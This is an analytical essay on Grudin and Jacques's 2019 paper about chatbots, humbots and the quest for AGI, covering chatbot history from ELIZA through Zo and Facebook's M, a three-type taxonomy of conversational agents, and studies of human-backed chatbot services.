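# Grudin and Jacques on chatbots, humbots and the quest for artificial general intelligence

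## The 2019 paper and the history of chatbots it reviews

*Chatbots, Humbots, and the Quest for Artificial General Intelligence* is a paper by Jonathan Grudin and Richard Jacques about conversational agents, software that people use by typing or speaking ordinary language. It appeared in the proceedings of CHI 2019, held in Glasgow in May. CHI is the main conference in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them.

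The abstract traces the chatbots of the 2010s back to a much older quest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to learn, understand and carry out tasks as broadly as a person. That quest branched into several pursuits. Developers eventually built hundreds of thousands of chatbots, and found good ones harder to make than they had expected. Some turned to "humbots", teams in which people handle the queries the bot cannot.

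Grudin studied mathematics and physics, took a doctorate in cognitive psychology, and spent years as the HCI person inside AI groups. From 1998 to 2022 he worked at Microsoft, one of the companies that launched chatbot platforms in 2016. Jacques was the lead author of a workshop proposal for the same conference as the 2019 paper, with Grudin among the six co-authors. In that proposal, *Conversational agents*, Jacques, Gerber and colleagues (2019) write that chatbots burst into prominence in 2016, followed by a wave of research, then more development, "and some use".

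In *ChatGPT and Chat History* (2023), Grudin writes that he and a strong team built a chatbot in 2018 and that it failed. He also retells the whole history of chatbots with ChatGPT in view, and refers readers to the 2019 paper for the literature up to 2018.

### Turing, ELIZA and PARRY

In June 1949 the London *Times* quoted Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime code breaker, as saying he saw no reason why a computer should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". A year later he proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge converses by typing with hidden contestants and tries to work out which of them are human. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, credit the test with inspiring later engineers. The test also made conversation the measure of machine intelligence, which is why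 a history of AGI can follow the development of chatbots.

In 1965, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT introduced ELIZA, the first program to keep a conversation going whatever the user typed. He described it in print in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, compared the sentence with a pattern for that keyword, and inserted the words captured by the pattern into a prewritten reply, swapping the pronouns.

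Time's *The Mind in the Machine* reprints a sample conversation in which the patient types "You don't argue with me." The program matches this to the pattern "you", then anything, then "me". It puts the middle ("don't argue with") into a template that begins "Why do you think I" and ends in "you", and replies "Why do you think I don't argue with you?" Other templates take nothing from the patient's sentence. The program answers "You are like my father in some ways" with "What resemblance do you see?", a reply it could have given to almost any comparison containing the word "like".

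People took to ELIZA anyway. According to Brinkman and Grudin, a colleague of Weizenbaum's asked him to leave the room so she could keep talking to it in private. Weizenbaum was unimpressed, and later said that only people who misunderstood ELIZA called it a sensation. Grudin adds that most people did misunderstand it, and that AI then received massive funding.

That order of events is doubtful. Grudin's own earlier work, *AI and HCI* (2009), dates the surge in funding to the early 1960s, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had turned attention back to science. Project MAC, the MIT program where Minsky worked, received $14 million (in 2009 dollars) for 1963, two years before ELIZA existed. ELIZA may have helped to sustain the funding, but it did not start it.

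PARRY, by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, simulated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Brinkman and Grudin credit it with passing a relatively rigorous Turing test, and Colby later built a business that used it to train therapists. The role helped a good deal, because a judge who expects a paranoid patient also expects the suspicion, evasion and odd changes of subject that a program produces when it can't follow the conversation.

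### The forecasts, and who paid for them

Grudin treats the early history of AI as mostly a history of its funding. Computers able to run AI programs were so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that only governments could buy them. Grudin writes that the prospect of human-level intelligence justified the spending, while an intelligent watch would not have. His example is the TX-2 at MIT, which he calls the most powerful computer of the late 1950s. It weighed over a ton and could do far less than a smartwatch. When Grudin showed its former chief architect an estimate of the cost, the architect said that there had been no accounting and that he would agree to any number.

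The same account explains the AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapse after AI fails to meet expectations. One customer had provided nearly all the funding, so when it lost patience, researchers had nowhere else to get money. In Grudin's 2009 account, a long winter set in after 1973, when the Lighthill Report to the British government all but ended AI funding in the UK. Two years later, the US defense research agency ARPA (later DARPA) closed its large speech-understanding program. Funding returned in the 1980s, after Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" AI effort. DARPA's researchers promised an autonomous land vehicle, a pilot's associate and a battlefield management system. Grudin writes that by the end of the decade, DARPA had spent $2 billion without getting any of the three.

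That last tally is a bit harsh, since DARPA reckoned that DART, a military planning tool from the program, saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay the investment. The AI winter of the 1970s may also have been less severe. The historian Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that the cuts hit only a handful of major laboratories and that public interest in the field kept growing.

A bigger difficulty is Grudin's 2023 claim that for a quarter of a century all AI research shared the goal of an intelligent conversational agent that would be our equal. His 2009 article describes a field whose favorite problems were theorem proving, chess and checkers. It also quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as wanting to treat the computer as "a tool for solving certain classes of problems". J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office from 1962 and paid for much of this work,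 was not convinced by the vision either. He wanted people and computers to work in partnership until such machines arrived, which he thought might take ten years or five hundred. So at least one of the field's funders had a goal other than human-level intelligence. The funding account still explains why AI depended on governments, but it explains less well what those governments thought they were paying for.

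Some early researchers were truly optimistic about artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders and later a Nobel laureate, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably be built by the end of the century.

The forecast that Grudin quotes at greatest length is also the least reliable. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months after it began to educate itself its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky insisted that *Life* had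 misquoted him, and both Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier record the complaint in their histories of AI. Grudin gives the quotation in 2009 and again in 2023 without mentioning the denial. Nobody can settle now what Minsky said, but Darrach's article gives Turing's first name as Ronald, which is a reason to doubt its accuracy.

The general point doesn't depend on Minsky's words, since Simon published his forecast himself. Darrach also checked Minsky's prediction with other AI researchers. Many thought his timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years instead, which gives 1985, but all of them agreed that the machine was coming. The dates and the claim of unanimity are more doubtful. Grudin presents these 1970 interviews as evidence of a consensus in 1960, and Brinkman and Grudin use Minsky's words to illustrate what the field's founders concluded in 1956. Darrach also found doubters, mostly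 hardware engineers, who regarded talk of autonomous computers as hoopla. It is fair to say that leading AI researchers expected human-level AI by the 1980s, but not that computer scientists in general did.

Such forecasts also affected the neighboring field of human-computer interaction (HCI). If machines were about to converse like people, there was little point in improving menus and screen layouts, and Grudin thinks this is much of the reason AI and HCI stayed apart for decades. AI had patient government sponsors and very expensive machines, while the HCI of the CHI conference looked to companies with mass-market products and quick returns. The two fields competed for money and students, and HCI did well when AI did badly. For example, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC and IBM during the AI winter of the 1970s.

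The see-saw between AI and HCI has exceptions. The first CHI conference met in 1983 and the Macintosh succeeded in 1985, both during an AI boom. Grudin answers that AI still took most of the funding and attention. He saw this at MCC, an American research consortium with a large AI program, which turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

### Prize winners and assistants

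From 1991 to 2019, the Loebner Prize offered a gold medal and cash for the program that best convinced judges it was human. Hundreds of teams competed. Minsky called the contest "obnoxious and stupid", and many academics agreed, but Grudin thinks it spurred research. That research largely produced clever ways to hide misunderstandings and missing knowledge. One program passed itself off to judges as a teenager writing in his second language. ALICE won three times and reportedly inspired the 2013 film *Her*. Mitsuku, now on the web as Kuki, won five times, including the last four contests. It could reason a little about objects and work out, for example, that people don't eat houses.

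Jabberwacky, which the public knows as Cleverbot, won the prize in 2005 and 2006 and had the most interesting design of the winners. It stored what people typed, eventually about a billion pairs of remarks and replies, rather than following a script like ELIZA's. When a user typed something, it searched the store for the same remark or a similar one and returned the reply a person had once given. Grudin calls this an analog of a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, the basis of ChatGPT). Both draw on a great mass of human writing, but Cleverbot could only return sentences that somebody had already typed, while a language model composes new ones.

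Cleverbot also picked up bad language from its users. A 2015 comparison that Brinkman and Grudin cite found profanity in 80% of Cleverbot exchanges, compared with 15% of exchanges between people.

None of ELIZA's descendants became a strong commercial success. The first well-funded conversational agents were less ambitious. Apple launched Siri in 2011 as an intelligent assistant, an agent that answers short requests on many subjects, and it too was a sensation. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Samsung followed with their own. Many people expected the assistants to take on harder and harder tasks until they approached AGI. Grudin writes that after a few years they had clearly stopped improving much. They played music, read out the weather, set alarms and told jokes. They were poor at selling things and didn't bring in the expected revenue, and Amazon's Alexa, the most prominent of them, lost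 a lot of money.

### The boom of 2016

Task-focused chatbots are agents built for a single job, such as taking a pizza order or answering a firm's customers. The idea was that a bot that only booked tables might succeed where a general assistant could not. Facebook set off the rush to build them in August 2015 by announcing M, a Messenger bot that would handle shopping and travel. In January 2016 Chris Messina, the inventor of the hashtag, declared 2016 the year of "conversational commerce". Within months Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the messaging company LINE had launched tools or platforms for building chatbots, and Slack had started a fund to invest in them.

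Microsoft made some of the largest claims. Microsoft Research's *Chatbots and Conversation As A Platform (CAAP)* (September 2016) quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicting that chatbots would have "as profound an impact as previous shifts we've had", namely the graphical interface, the web browser and the touchscreen. Booking a flight or buying a shirt would become as easy as sending a text message. The same page lists Tay among the bots the group had worked on. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay that spring after sixteen hours in public.

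Facebook counted more than 11,000 Messenger bots within a few months of opening its tools to developers in April 2016. Pandorabots, an older platform, claimed 285,000. By the end of 2017, the platforms' reports added up to around a million bots worldwide. But the platforms did the counting, as Grudin points out, and they had good reason to count generously. Their totals included bots that were abandoned soon after they were started as well as bots that served customers. The totals therefore measure how many people tried to build a bot, and Brinkman and Grudin accurately describe hundreds of thousands as "underway" within a year of 2015.

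Consultants then extended the curve. The forecasts that Grudin collects from the research firm Gartner make painful reading:

- On 16 October 2016, that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on traditional mobile apps.
- On 4 November 2016, that by 2020 80% of new enterprise applications would use chatbots.
- In 2017, that by 2022 chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions.

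Grudin calls these projections "hopelessly exaggerated", and Gartner's later figures support him. Gartner reported that 27% of organizations had a chatbot in 2021, and in 2022 it predicted that chatbots would be the main customer service channel for about a quarter of organizations by 2027. These figures count organizations rather than interactions, so they do not strictly refute the 85% projection, but they are very hard to reconcile with it.

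Grudin dates the turn of opinion against chatbots to January 2018. The technology site TechCrunch had run 14 excited articles about them in the last five months of 2017. Then *Inc.* magazine published a piece on Ethan Bloch, whose company Digit had reorganized itself around bots and who had concluded that the trend was hype. Bloch was not sure chatbots could be called dead, because he did not know "if they were ever alive". David Feldman, an analyst who had promoted the technology, published an article titled "Chatbots: What Happened?" Two articles are thin evidence for dating a change of mood to a single month, but Facebook also shut down M that month, and the peer-reviewed studies from 2016 to 2018 that Grudin cites similarly found that users settled for simple requests or gave up.

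## Three types of conversational agent

People use the word "chatbot" for Siri, a pizza bot on Messenger and a program like Mitsuku that will talk about anything. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, Grudin and Jacques sorted agents by the breadth and depth of their interactions into three types: intelligent assistants, task-focused chatbots and virtual companions. A virtual companion is built to hold long conversations on any subject, as ELIZA was. In 2023 Grudin listed the types in a table with a typical session length for each, counted in exchanges. An exchange is one statement by the user and the agent's reply.

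| Type | Breadth and depth | Typical session | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent assistants | Broad, shallow | 1 to 3 exchanges | Siri, Cortana, Alexa, Google Assistant, Bixby |
| Task-focused chatbots | Narrow, deep | 3 to 7 exchanges | Domino's pizza bot, customer service bots, video game characters that no player controls |
| Virtual companions | Broad, deep | Ten to hundreds of exchanges | ELIZA, ALICE, Cleverbot, Tay, Zo, Replika, ChatGPT, Bard, Bing AI Chat |

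Depth is harder to define than breadth. Grudin calls Alexa's knowledge shallow and a task-focused chatbot's coverage of its one task deep, so depth there means how much the agent knows or can do. But ELIZA also counts as deep, even though Brinkman and Grudin write that it "knew almost nothing". For ELIZA, depth can only mean the ability to keep talking about a subject. The ambiguity mattered little before large language models, because the agents that chatted about everything didn't know much about anything. It matters for ChatGPT, which is deep in both senses.

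Brinkman and Grudin reprinted the table a year later with small changes. They listed virtual companions as having "unlimited exchanges" and dropped the category's alternative label, "AGIs". That label was confusing for ELIZA, because Grudin had used it for agents built in pursuit of general intelligence.

### Booking a table

Conversations with an intelligent assistant last only an exchange or two. Grudin describes the aim of such agents as "get in and out". If someone wants a table for four on Friday evening, the assistant will name a nearby Italian restaurant, perhaps with its phone number, but these agents were not much use for making the reservation itself.

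A task-focused chatbot typically takes the booking using a frame, a list of slots it must fill before it can act. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain frames in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. For a restaurant, the slots might be the day, the time, the number of people and a name. The program pulls out of each sentence any words that fill a slot and asks about the slots that are still empty. For example, "A table for four on Friday" fills two slots, so the program only has to ask for the time and the name. Once it has filled every slot, it queries the database and reports back.

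This explains why a session lasts three to seven exchanges, which is about as long as it takes to fill the blanks and confirm the result. It also explains why these bots are narrow. A question about parking matches no slot, and many such bots needed a person on hand to answer it.

A virtual companion such as Zo would probably have asked who was coming to dinner, or offered an opinion about pasta. It could have kept chatting for an hour without booking a table.

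### Other ways to sort them

Grudin will not call virtual companions "chatbots", because readers would confuse them with the task-focused kind. In the 2021 draft of their chapter, Jurafsky and Martin do almost the reverse, reserving the word for programs that imitate the loose chat people have with one another, mainly for entertainment. They put agents that help with a task in a separate class. They consider ELIZA the most important chatbot, but class a pizza bot as a task agent along with Siri and Alexa, which merges two of Grudin's types. They acknowledge in a footnote that the public uses "chatbot" for all these agents.

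Neither usage has become standard. *Software-Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), a survey of the research literature, found no taxonomy that researchers generally use, so it treats "chatbot" and "conversational agent" as synonyms.

In *Different Chatbots for Different Purposes*, Følstad, Skjuve and Brandtzaeg (2019) classify chatbots by how long the provider intends the relationship with the user to last and by who leads the conversation, not by subject matter. In a short-term relationship, the bot treats returning users as new, while in a long-term one it uses what it has stored about them. Users can type what they like in a user-driven conversation, while in a chatbot-driven one the bot follows a script or offers menus.

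They applied the scheme to 57 chatbots, most of them on Messenger, which Følstad tried out himself. The bots came from press recommendations, an award and a survey of users, so the sample was biased towards bots that people had noticed. Even among these, 44 were chatbot-driven, meaning that the user didn't steer the conversation. Most of the celebrated bots of the boom therefore fell short of the talk of replacing the web browser.

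This scheme groups agents differently from Grudin's types. It puts Google Assistant with Mitsuku because both let the user lead and both are for long-term use, whereas Grudin would put Google Assistant with Alexa and Mitsuku with ELIZA. It classes Zo as user-driven but short-term, like the customer service bot of the bank DNB. Zo forgot people, a weakness that this placement captures but for which Grudin's table has no column. Woebot is hard to place in Grudin's table. It is a self-help bot with a narrow subject and brief daily sessions, but it takes users through a long program that depends on their coming back.

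### Tay and Zo

Microsoft's experience with virtual companions began badly with Tay, which it released in 2016. Tay engaged people by repeating their statements and elaborating on them, a habit that is harmless in an imitation therapist but dangerous in a famous company's product. Organized groups of trolls found and shared weaknesses in Tay's defenses, and soon had it producing racist and sexually explicit remarks, which led Microsoft to withdraw it quickly. Cleverbot stayed up even though its users had long enjoyed coaxing improper remarks out of it. Grudin's explanation is that the risk grows with the company's prominence. Microsoft had also had some warning, since in 2007 it withdrew a Santa Claus bot from MSN Messenger over sexually explicit replies.

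Later in 2016 Microsoft released Zo, which it presented as a quirky 21-year-old woman. More than a million people talked to it before the company retired it in 2019. Zo worked largely by retrieval. The engineers scraped more than 80 million pairs of statements and responses from public discussion forums, removed personal information and paraphrased the text to disguise its source. They indexed the pairs much as a search engine indexes web pages. When a user typed "hello, how are you", Zo looked up identical or similar statements, a machine-learning model ranked them, and Zo returned the response from the chosen pair. This is close to Cleverbot's method, with Microsoft's search technology and a trained ranking model added.

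Each message triggered one of four kinds of processor:

- Chat processors, the main kind, retrieved or generated replies on a broad range of subjects.
- Block processors caught objectionable messages and returned stock replies meant to change the subject. A user who kept setting them off got a timeout.
- Editorial processors answered common, harmless questions, such as how old Zo was, with stock replies that suited its character.
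- Skill processors ran games and other fixed routines, and the team added a new one every week.

Zo kept almost nothing from a conversation except a few keywords, such as names and colors. Its replies could express love for a singer and later hatred for the same singer, presumably because they came from two different strangers on a forum. To make Zo more consistent, human editors chose its favorite foods and music, deleted pairs that contradicted those tastes and boosted pairs that supported them. Despite the inconsistencies, many users refused to believe they were talking to a bot.

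Keeping Zo out of trouble took far more work than giving it tastes. The list of words and phrases that triggered a defense soon passed 100,000 entries, and words like "shoot" and "weed", which can be innocent or not, needed software that looked at the context. More than 900 trolls, organized through the forums 4chan and 8chan, once sent Zo almost 200,000 messages over six days. The staff noticed the attack when the word "Tay" suddenly grew in the word cloud they used for monitoring, and they eventually stopped it. Unlike a pizza bot, which can ignore everything except pizza, an agent that takes on any subject has to keep dealing with the subjects that trolls bring to it.

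### Why people talked to Zo

Brinkman and Grudin wanted to know why people chatted with Zo. They sampled 2,000 users from its first year, 500 from each of four platforms: Facebook Messenger, Kik, GroupMe and GroupMe's direct messages. A team studied 100 logs and listed seven motivations with 18 subdivisions. Three judges then read each user's complete log and picked the main motivation. If they disagreed, more judges joined until three agreed, up to a maximum of seven judges.

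The judges reached a decision for 93% of users, but that figure overstates how well they agreed. The first three judges concurred on only 20% of users, and 30% required six or seven judges. Seven judges choosing at random among seven motivations would produce at least three matching votes about 44% of the time. Agreement was therefore well above chance, but many users were on the border between two categories. Some of this ambiguity reflected real changes in users' behavior, since almost everyone began by testing Zo and most who stayed then found another use for it.

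About a quarter of the sample tried Zo briefly and left. Among the rest, the most common motivation was conversation for its own sake, at 31%. These people talked about the weather, argued with Zo for fun, asked what it thought of Nicki Minaj or practiced their English. Another 17% only tested Zo, 16% were trolls, 12% came for the skills, 10% wanted sexual or romantic talk and 9% wanted companionship. The remaining users mainly wanted to abuse Zo verbally. The researchers balanced the sample across platforms and levels of use, so these percentages can't be applied to all of Zo's million users.

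Fewer people used Zo for companionship than for conversation, but they stayed longer, averaging 127 exchanges in total. Skills users averaged 40, the lowest of any group, which embarrassed the design team, who had thought of skills as a main attraction. Brinkman and Grudin rightly add that the games did not necessarily put anyone off. People who didn't much care for Zo may have been more likely to choose the games.

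Session length is the more useful number for judging the three types. Skills users averaged 7.5 exchanges per session, about what Grudin's table gives for a task-focused chatbot. Each of the other groups averaged between 12 and 24. Zo therefore had both short, task-like sessions and longer ones, depending on what people wanted. Even the longer averages are near the bottom of the "ten to hundreds" range, so "unlimited" describes what Zo allowed better than what people usually did.

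Long sessions also didn't mean long relations. The tenth of users with the longest sessions came back fewer times, and the most frequent visitors had shorter sessions. A good description of a virtual companion needs both the length of a session, which Grudin's table records, and the length of the relation, which Følstad and colleagues record.

### Where ChatGPT belongs

Grudin classified ChatGPT as a virtual companion. His definitions more or less required this, because ChatGPT can sustain a conversation on any subject. Liu and colleagues adopted the same types a year later but classified ChatGPT as an intelligent assistant, alongside Siri and Alexa. They describe assistants as versatile but offering "more surface-level interactions", which hardly fits ChatGPT, so they seem to have classified it by what people use it for.

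Liu and colleagues compared about 950,000 posts about conversational agents on Twitter in the US and on Weibo in China, from July 2017 to January 2023. They measured how closely the posts associated each type of agent with words for warmth, on a scale from −2 to 2. Virtual companions scored 0.60 and intelligent assistants 0.28. This is weak evidence about the types, because the study included only one companion per country, Replika in the US and XiaoIce (an earlier chatbot related to Zo) in China. Those two were also the only agents they classed as human-like in appearance, which may explain the higher warmth score.

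Their counts of what people did with the agents are more informative. On Twitter, 44.2% of posts concerned tasks such as setting an alarm, and 3.7% concerned social uses such as joking or flirting. On Weibo, the figures were 10.9% and 16.8%. Many of the Chinese posts described people socializing with Siri and similar assistants, which their makers had designed for errands. Almost all of these posts predate ChatGPT, so even then a product's type was a poor predictor of how people used it.

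Brinkman and Grudin are unsure how to classify ChatGPT. They list it as a virtual companion but then contrast it with Zo, saying that Zo was meant to build relationships while generative AI supports transactions. They also expected that few people would want to discuss having a romance with it.

Later research suggests the contrast is less clear. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika and interviewed 30. People generally used each product as advertised, ChatGPT for getting things done and Replika for company. But they often moved between the two uses, and some had Replika help with their writing or confided in ChatGPT about their feelings. Both products attracted people with personal, emotionally resonant replies and with qualities no human friend has, such as being available at any hour and never losing patience.

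Manoli and colleagues conclude that companionship and assistance lie on a spectrum. Everyone in their survey used one of the products for more than three hours a week, so the survey can show that these crossover uses exist but not how common they are. The earlier research they cite is a better guide to how common they are, and suggests that around a fifth of ChatGPT's users treat it as a social and emotional companion and about a tenth of Replika's use it for practical purposes.

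The difference is also fading inside the software. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built on large language models. Both kinds had long-term memory, a timer that runs the model while the user is away, and a way to message the user first. An assistant uses these to continue a task. A companion may use the timer to write a diary entry about its own afternoon, and then message the user only for the sake of the relationship. One project, Letta Code, fitted neither group because its developers present it as both.

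Feng and colleagues classified the projects by their developers' stated purpose without running any of them, so they can't show how differently the agents behave in practice. They also interviewed ten women who had made companions out of general-purpose models. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience when they started. A sample of ten volunteers can't establish how common this is, and "few" may still be right for romance with ChatGPT, but people who want a romantic companion no longer need a product designed for that purpose.

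Jurafsky and Martin have revised their textbook in the same direction. By January 2025, they wrote that modern systems "incorporate aspects of both" chatbots and task-oriented systems. The full August 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has no chapter on chatbots, and frames have moved to an online appendix. In the new introduction, they describe the language models that readers know as agents that hold conversations and act in the world.

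So the types now describe uses better than products. An agent of this kind, given the right tools, can suggest a restaurant, book the table and then spend an hour discussing whether the date is a good idea. Grudin's three rows still describe those three conversations fairly well, along with products like Replika that are designed mainly for one of them. The session lengths are less useful now. An exchange starts with the user, so there is no way to count conversations that a companion starts. And an agent that takes one request, works through a long task and reports back has had only one exchange, even though the interaction isn't shallow.

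## Why chatbots needed people behind them

A task-focused chatbot works well as long as customers want what its developers expected. Exceptions are requests the developers didn't plan for, such as a booking for four people that might become five. Grudin attributes the disappointment after 2016 mainly to exceptions, and his main example is M, the Facebook bot that had started the rush.

### Facebook's M

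Facebook's M handled shopping, travel and restaurant bookings. Griffith (2015) reports in *Facebook, Google, and the battle for mobile intent* that it could also plan a birthday party or wait on hold with the cable company. The software could not do all this alone, so Facebook employed human "trainers" to work alongside it.

According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, M's software drafted a reply to each request and a contractor read it. If the draft made sense, the contractor sent it, which marked it as a good answer. Otherwise the contractor wrote a better one for the system to learn from. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* reported in 2015 that the contractors also made phone calls and did extra research. Facebook hoped that M would eventually need them less. In November 2015 David Marcus, the head of Messenger,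 thought there was "a good chance" of offering M widely.

Facebook closed M in January 2018, saying it had learned a lot about what people wanted from an assistant. According to Grudin, Facebook meant to collect the exceptions and automate them, but there were too many. Testers had been using M since the fall of 2015, and contractors had answered them around the clock for more than two years, so the attempt lasted longer than Grudin's release date of 2017 suggests.

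Facebook did not itself give Grudin's explanation, but a second-hand account offers some support for it. Leek (2016), in *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?*, summarizes a press article in which Facebook first estimated that it needed tens of thousands of examples before a bot could replace a person, and later millions or more.

M Suggestions, the part of M that survived, had no people behind it. Facebook released it to the public in April 2017. It scanned Messenger conversations and proposed stickers, polls and the like. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reports that when a reporter and her friend were discussing a novel with bloodless corpses, M suggested that they make dinner plans.

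### Why the exceptions don't run out

An invented example shows how quickly small errors add up. Suppose a restaurant bot has to get five details right: the day, the time, the number of people, the name and any special request. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right about 77.4% of the time (0.95⁵). About 226 of every 1,000 bookings would then need a person. To complete 99% of bookings unaided, the bot would have to get each detail right 99.8% of the time.

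The natural remedy is to study the failures and automate the most common exceptions first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the most common kind of exception spoils 40 bookings in every 1,000, the second most common half as many, the third a third as many, and so on. The 226 failures would then come from about 160 kinds of exception.

| Kinds of exception automated | Bookings per 1,000 that still need a person |
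|---|---|
| None | 226 |
| The 10 commonest | 109 |
| The 20 commonest | 82 |
| The 50 commonest | 46 |
| The 100 commonest | 19 |

The first ten fixes save 117 bookings in every 1,000, while the last ten save fewer than three, although each may take an engineer just as long. Rare exceptions are also harder to learn from. The most common exception comes up once in 25 bookings and the rarest once in 4,000, so collecting a hundred examples of the rarest takes about 400,000 bookings. An estimate of tens of thousands can easily grow into millions this way.

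This arithmetic depends on every kind of exception needing its own fix. That is largely true of a bot built from slots and prewritten replies, but not of a large language model, which may handle a request that nobody planned for.

### The humbot

If the exceptions will keep coming, a company can turn its chatbot into a humbot by having people handle them. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, call this a hybrid service agent. They studied one at a multinational telecommunications company, where the chatbot, Lisa, introduced itself as automated while a team of employees worked out of sight.

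Lisa first matched each message to one of a set of intents. "I want to cancel my contract", for example, matched the intent "churn", which had a prewritten reply. If the software's confidence score for the match was above 0.95, Lisa sent the reply. Otherwise an employee got a notification with Lisa's suggested reply, if there was one, and could approve it, edit it or write a new one.

Each step can go wrong. If the bot is confident but wrong, the customer gets a bad answer and no employee hears about it. Lowering the confidence threshold produces more of these mistakes, while raising it gives employees work that the bot could have done. If the handover leaves out the earlier conversation, the customer has to explain everything again. The employee may also be busy or lack the authority to solve the problem.

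Over two weeks in February 2019, employees stepped in during 60.8% of Lisa's chats, even though they wrote only about one in seven of the messages customers received. Like the restaurant example, these real chats show that a bot can handle most messages and still need help with most conversations.

Needing people behind a chatbot weakens the business case for using it to replace staff. Grudin describes a company that built a chatbot to replace low-paid employees doing routine work. It was unhappy to learn that it would have to keep some of them, along with highly paid engineers to maintain the bot. Reducing the number of customers who need a person doesn't reduce the payroll in proportion either, because somebody has to be on duty at night whether ten customers need help or two. Facebook's M had the same problem on a larger scale. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M*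 (2018) argues that a service with people behind it could never have grown far beyond its small test.

Even good bots could fail commercially. Grudin recalls three that suited their tasks perfectly and worked well, "even brilliantly", but all three have shut down. One team spent years automating a single task so that it no longer needed people, then found the market was too small. Another bot won customers too slowly to pay for its developers and operators. An airline retired the third, a check-in assistant with the persona of a young woman, because so many users sent it sexually abusive messages.

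### Telling customers about the people

Gnewuch and colleagues also tested what happens when a company admits that people are involved. They randomly assigned 8,966 of Lisa's customers to four groups. One group heard at the start that a human colleague would read any message Lisa couldn't answer. Another heard this only when a colleague stepped in, a third heard it both times, and the fourth never heard it.

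The researchers estimate that telling customers about the employees behind Lisa raised the cost of the human part of the service by 38% to 70%. Employees wrote 0.74 messages per chat when the company didn't mention them and 1.26 when it mentioned them both times. They wrote more because customers who knew that a person might be reading used longer, more natural sentences, which Lisa handled less well than blunt keywords like "wrong bill". A second experiment, conducted online, traced the change in how people wrote to their wish to make a good impression.

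Disclosure didn't make the chats better at solving customers' problems, so the company had a financial reason to keep quiet about its staff. Language models handle full sentences much better than Lisa did, so this cost is probably smaller today.

### What users expected

A humbot can help with a harder request only if someone makes it, and Luger and Sellen (2016) found in *Like Having a Really bad PA* that many people stop making such requests. They interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now or Cortana, nine men and five women, by phone or Skype between November 2014 and February 2015. Most were British, and all had used an assistant for at least a month.

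Most users had begun by playing with their assistants, for instance by asking for jokes. The witty replies made the assistants seem more intelligent than they were, and half of the users said they didn't know what their assistant could do. People with less technical knowledge tended to expect more. When an assistant failed at an important task, most gave it between two and six chances, then went back to using it for reminders and weather forecasts. One woman concluded, "no, you're always going to be rubbish". Many would not let the assistant make a phone call, for fear it would ring the wrong person.

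We can't tell from fourteen volunteers how common any of this was. But Luger and Sellen recruited only people who were still using an assistant, so they missed anyone who had given up completely, and disappointment may have been greater than they found. Their interviews also suggest that a failed request can discourage users from making other requests later, a problem the restaurant example leaves out.

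### Chorus and Evorus

Researchers led by Ting-Hao Huang at Carnegie Mellon University started instead with people and added software later. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes Chorus, an assistant on Google Hangouts whose replies came almost entirely from people. It hired them for each conversation through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers proposed replies and voted on them, and Chorus sent any reply that 40% of those present supported. A shared board of facts helped workers who joined late catch up.

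In the first month, 59 users held 320 conversations, which lasted almost 11 minutes on average. Users could ask about anything, including which suitcases to take on a flight. But finding workers at short notice was difficult and expensive, and workers often couldn't tell when a conversation had finished. They kept asking whether there was anything else, and one user eventually asked them why.

In *Evorus*, Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) then added software that could gradually take over from the workers. Four chatbots proposed replies alongside the workers, and another program cast some of the votes. A later version used the workers' votes to learn which chatbot suited which message. The plan resembled Facebook's for M, except that the researchers published the results.

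Software supplied 12.44% of the replies in the first phase, and the average cost of a reply fell by about a third, from $0.211 to $0.142. The saving per conversation was smaller. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2020) reports an average of 13.58 replies from workers and 1.93 from chatbots, compared with 12.98 from workers without automation. At those prices, a conversation cost about $2.20 instead of $2.74, a saving of about a fifth. Workers wrote no fewer replies than before, though users also sent more messages. The two versions ran in different months, so other changes may also have affected the cost.

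The most successful chatbot in this phase picked stock phrases at random, such as "Can you provide some more details?" Workers accepted 42% of its suggestions, compared with 31% to 33% for the three bots that tried to find a relevant answer. They accepted 72% of suggestions from people.

To check quality, the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers rate 100 of the conversations from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | People only | With automatic replies |
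|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.47 | 3.57 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 3.74 |
| Responsiveness | 3.88 | 3.52 |
| Comfort | 3.56 | 3.66 |

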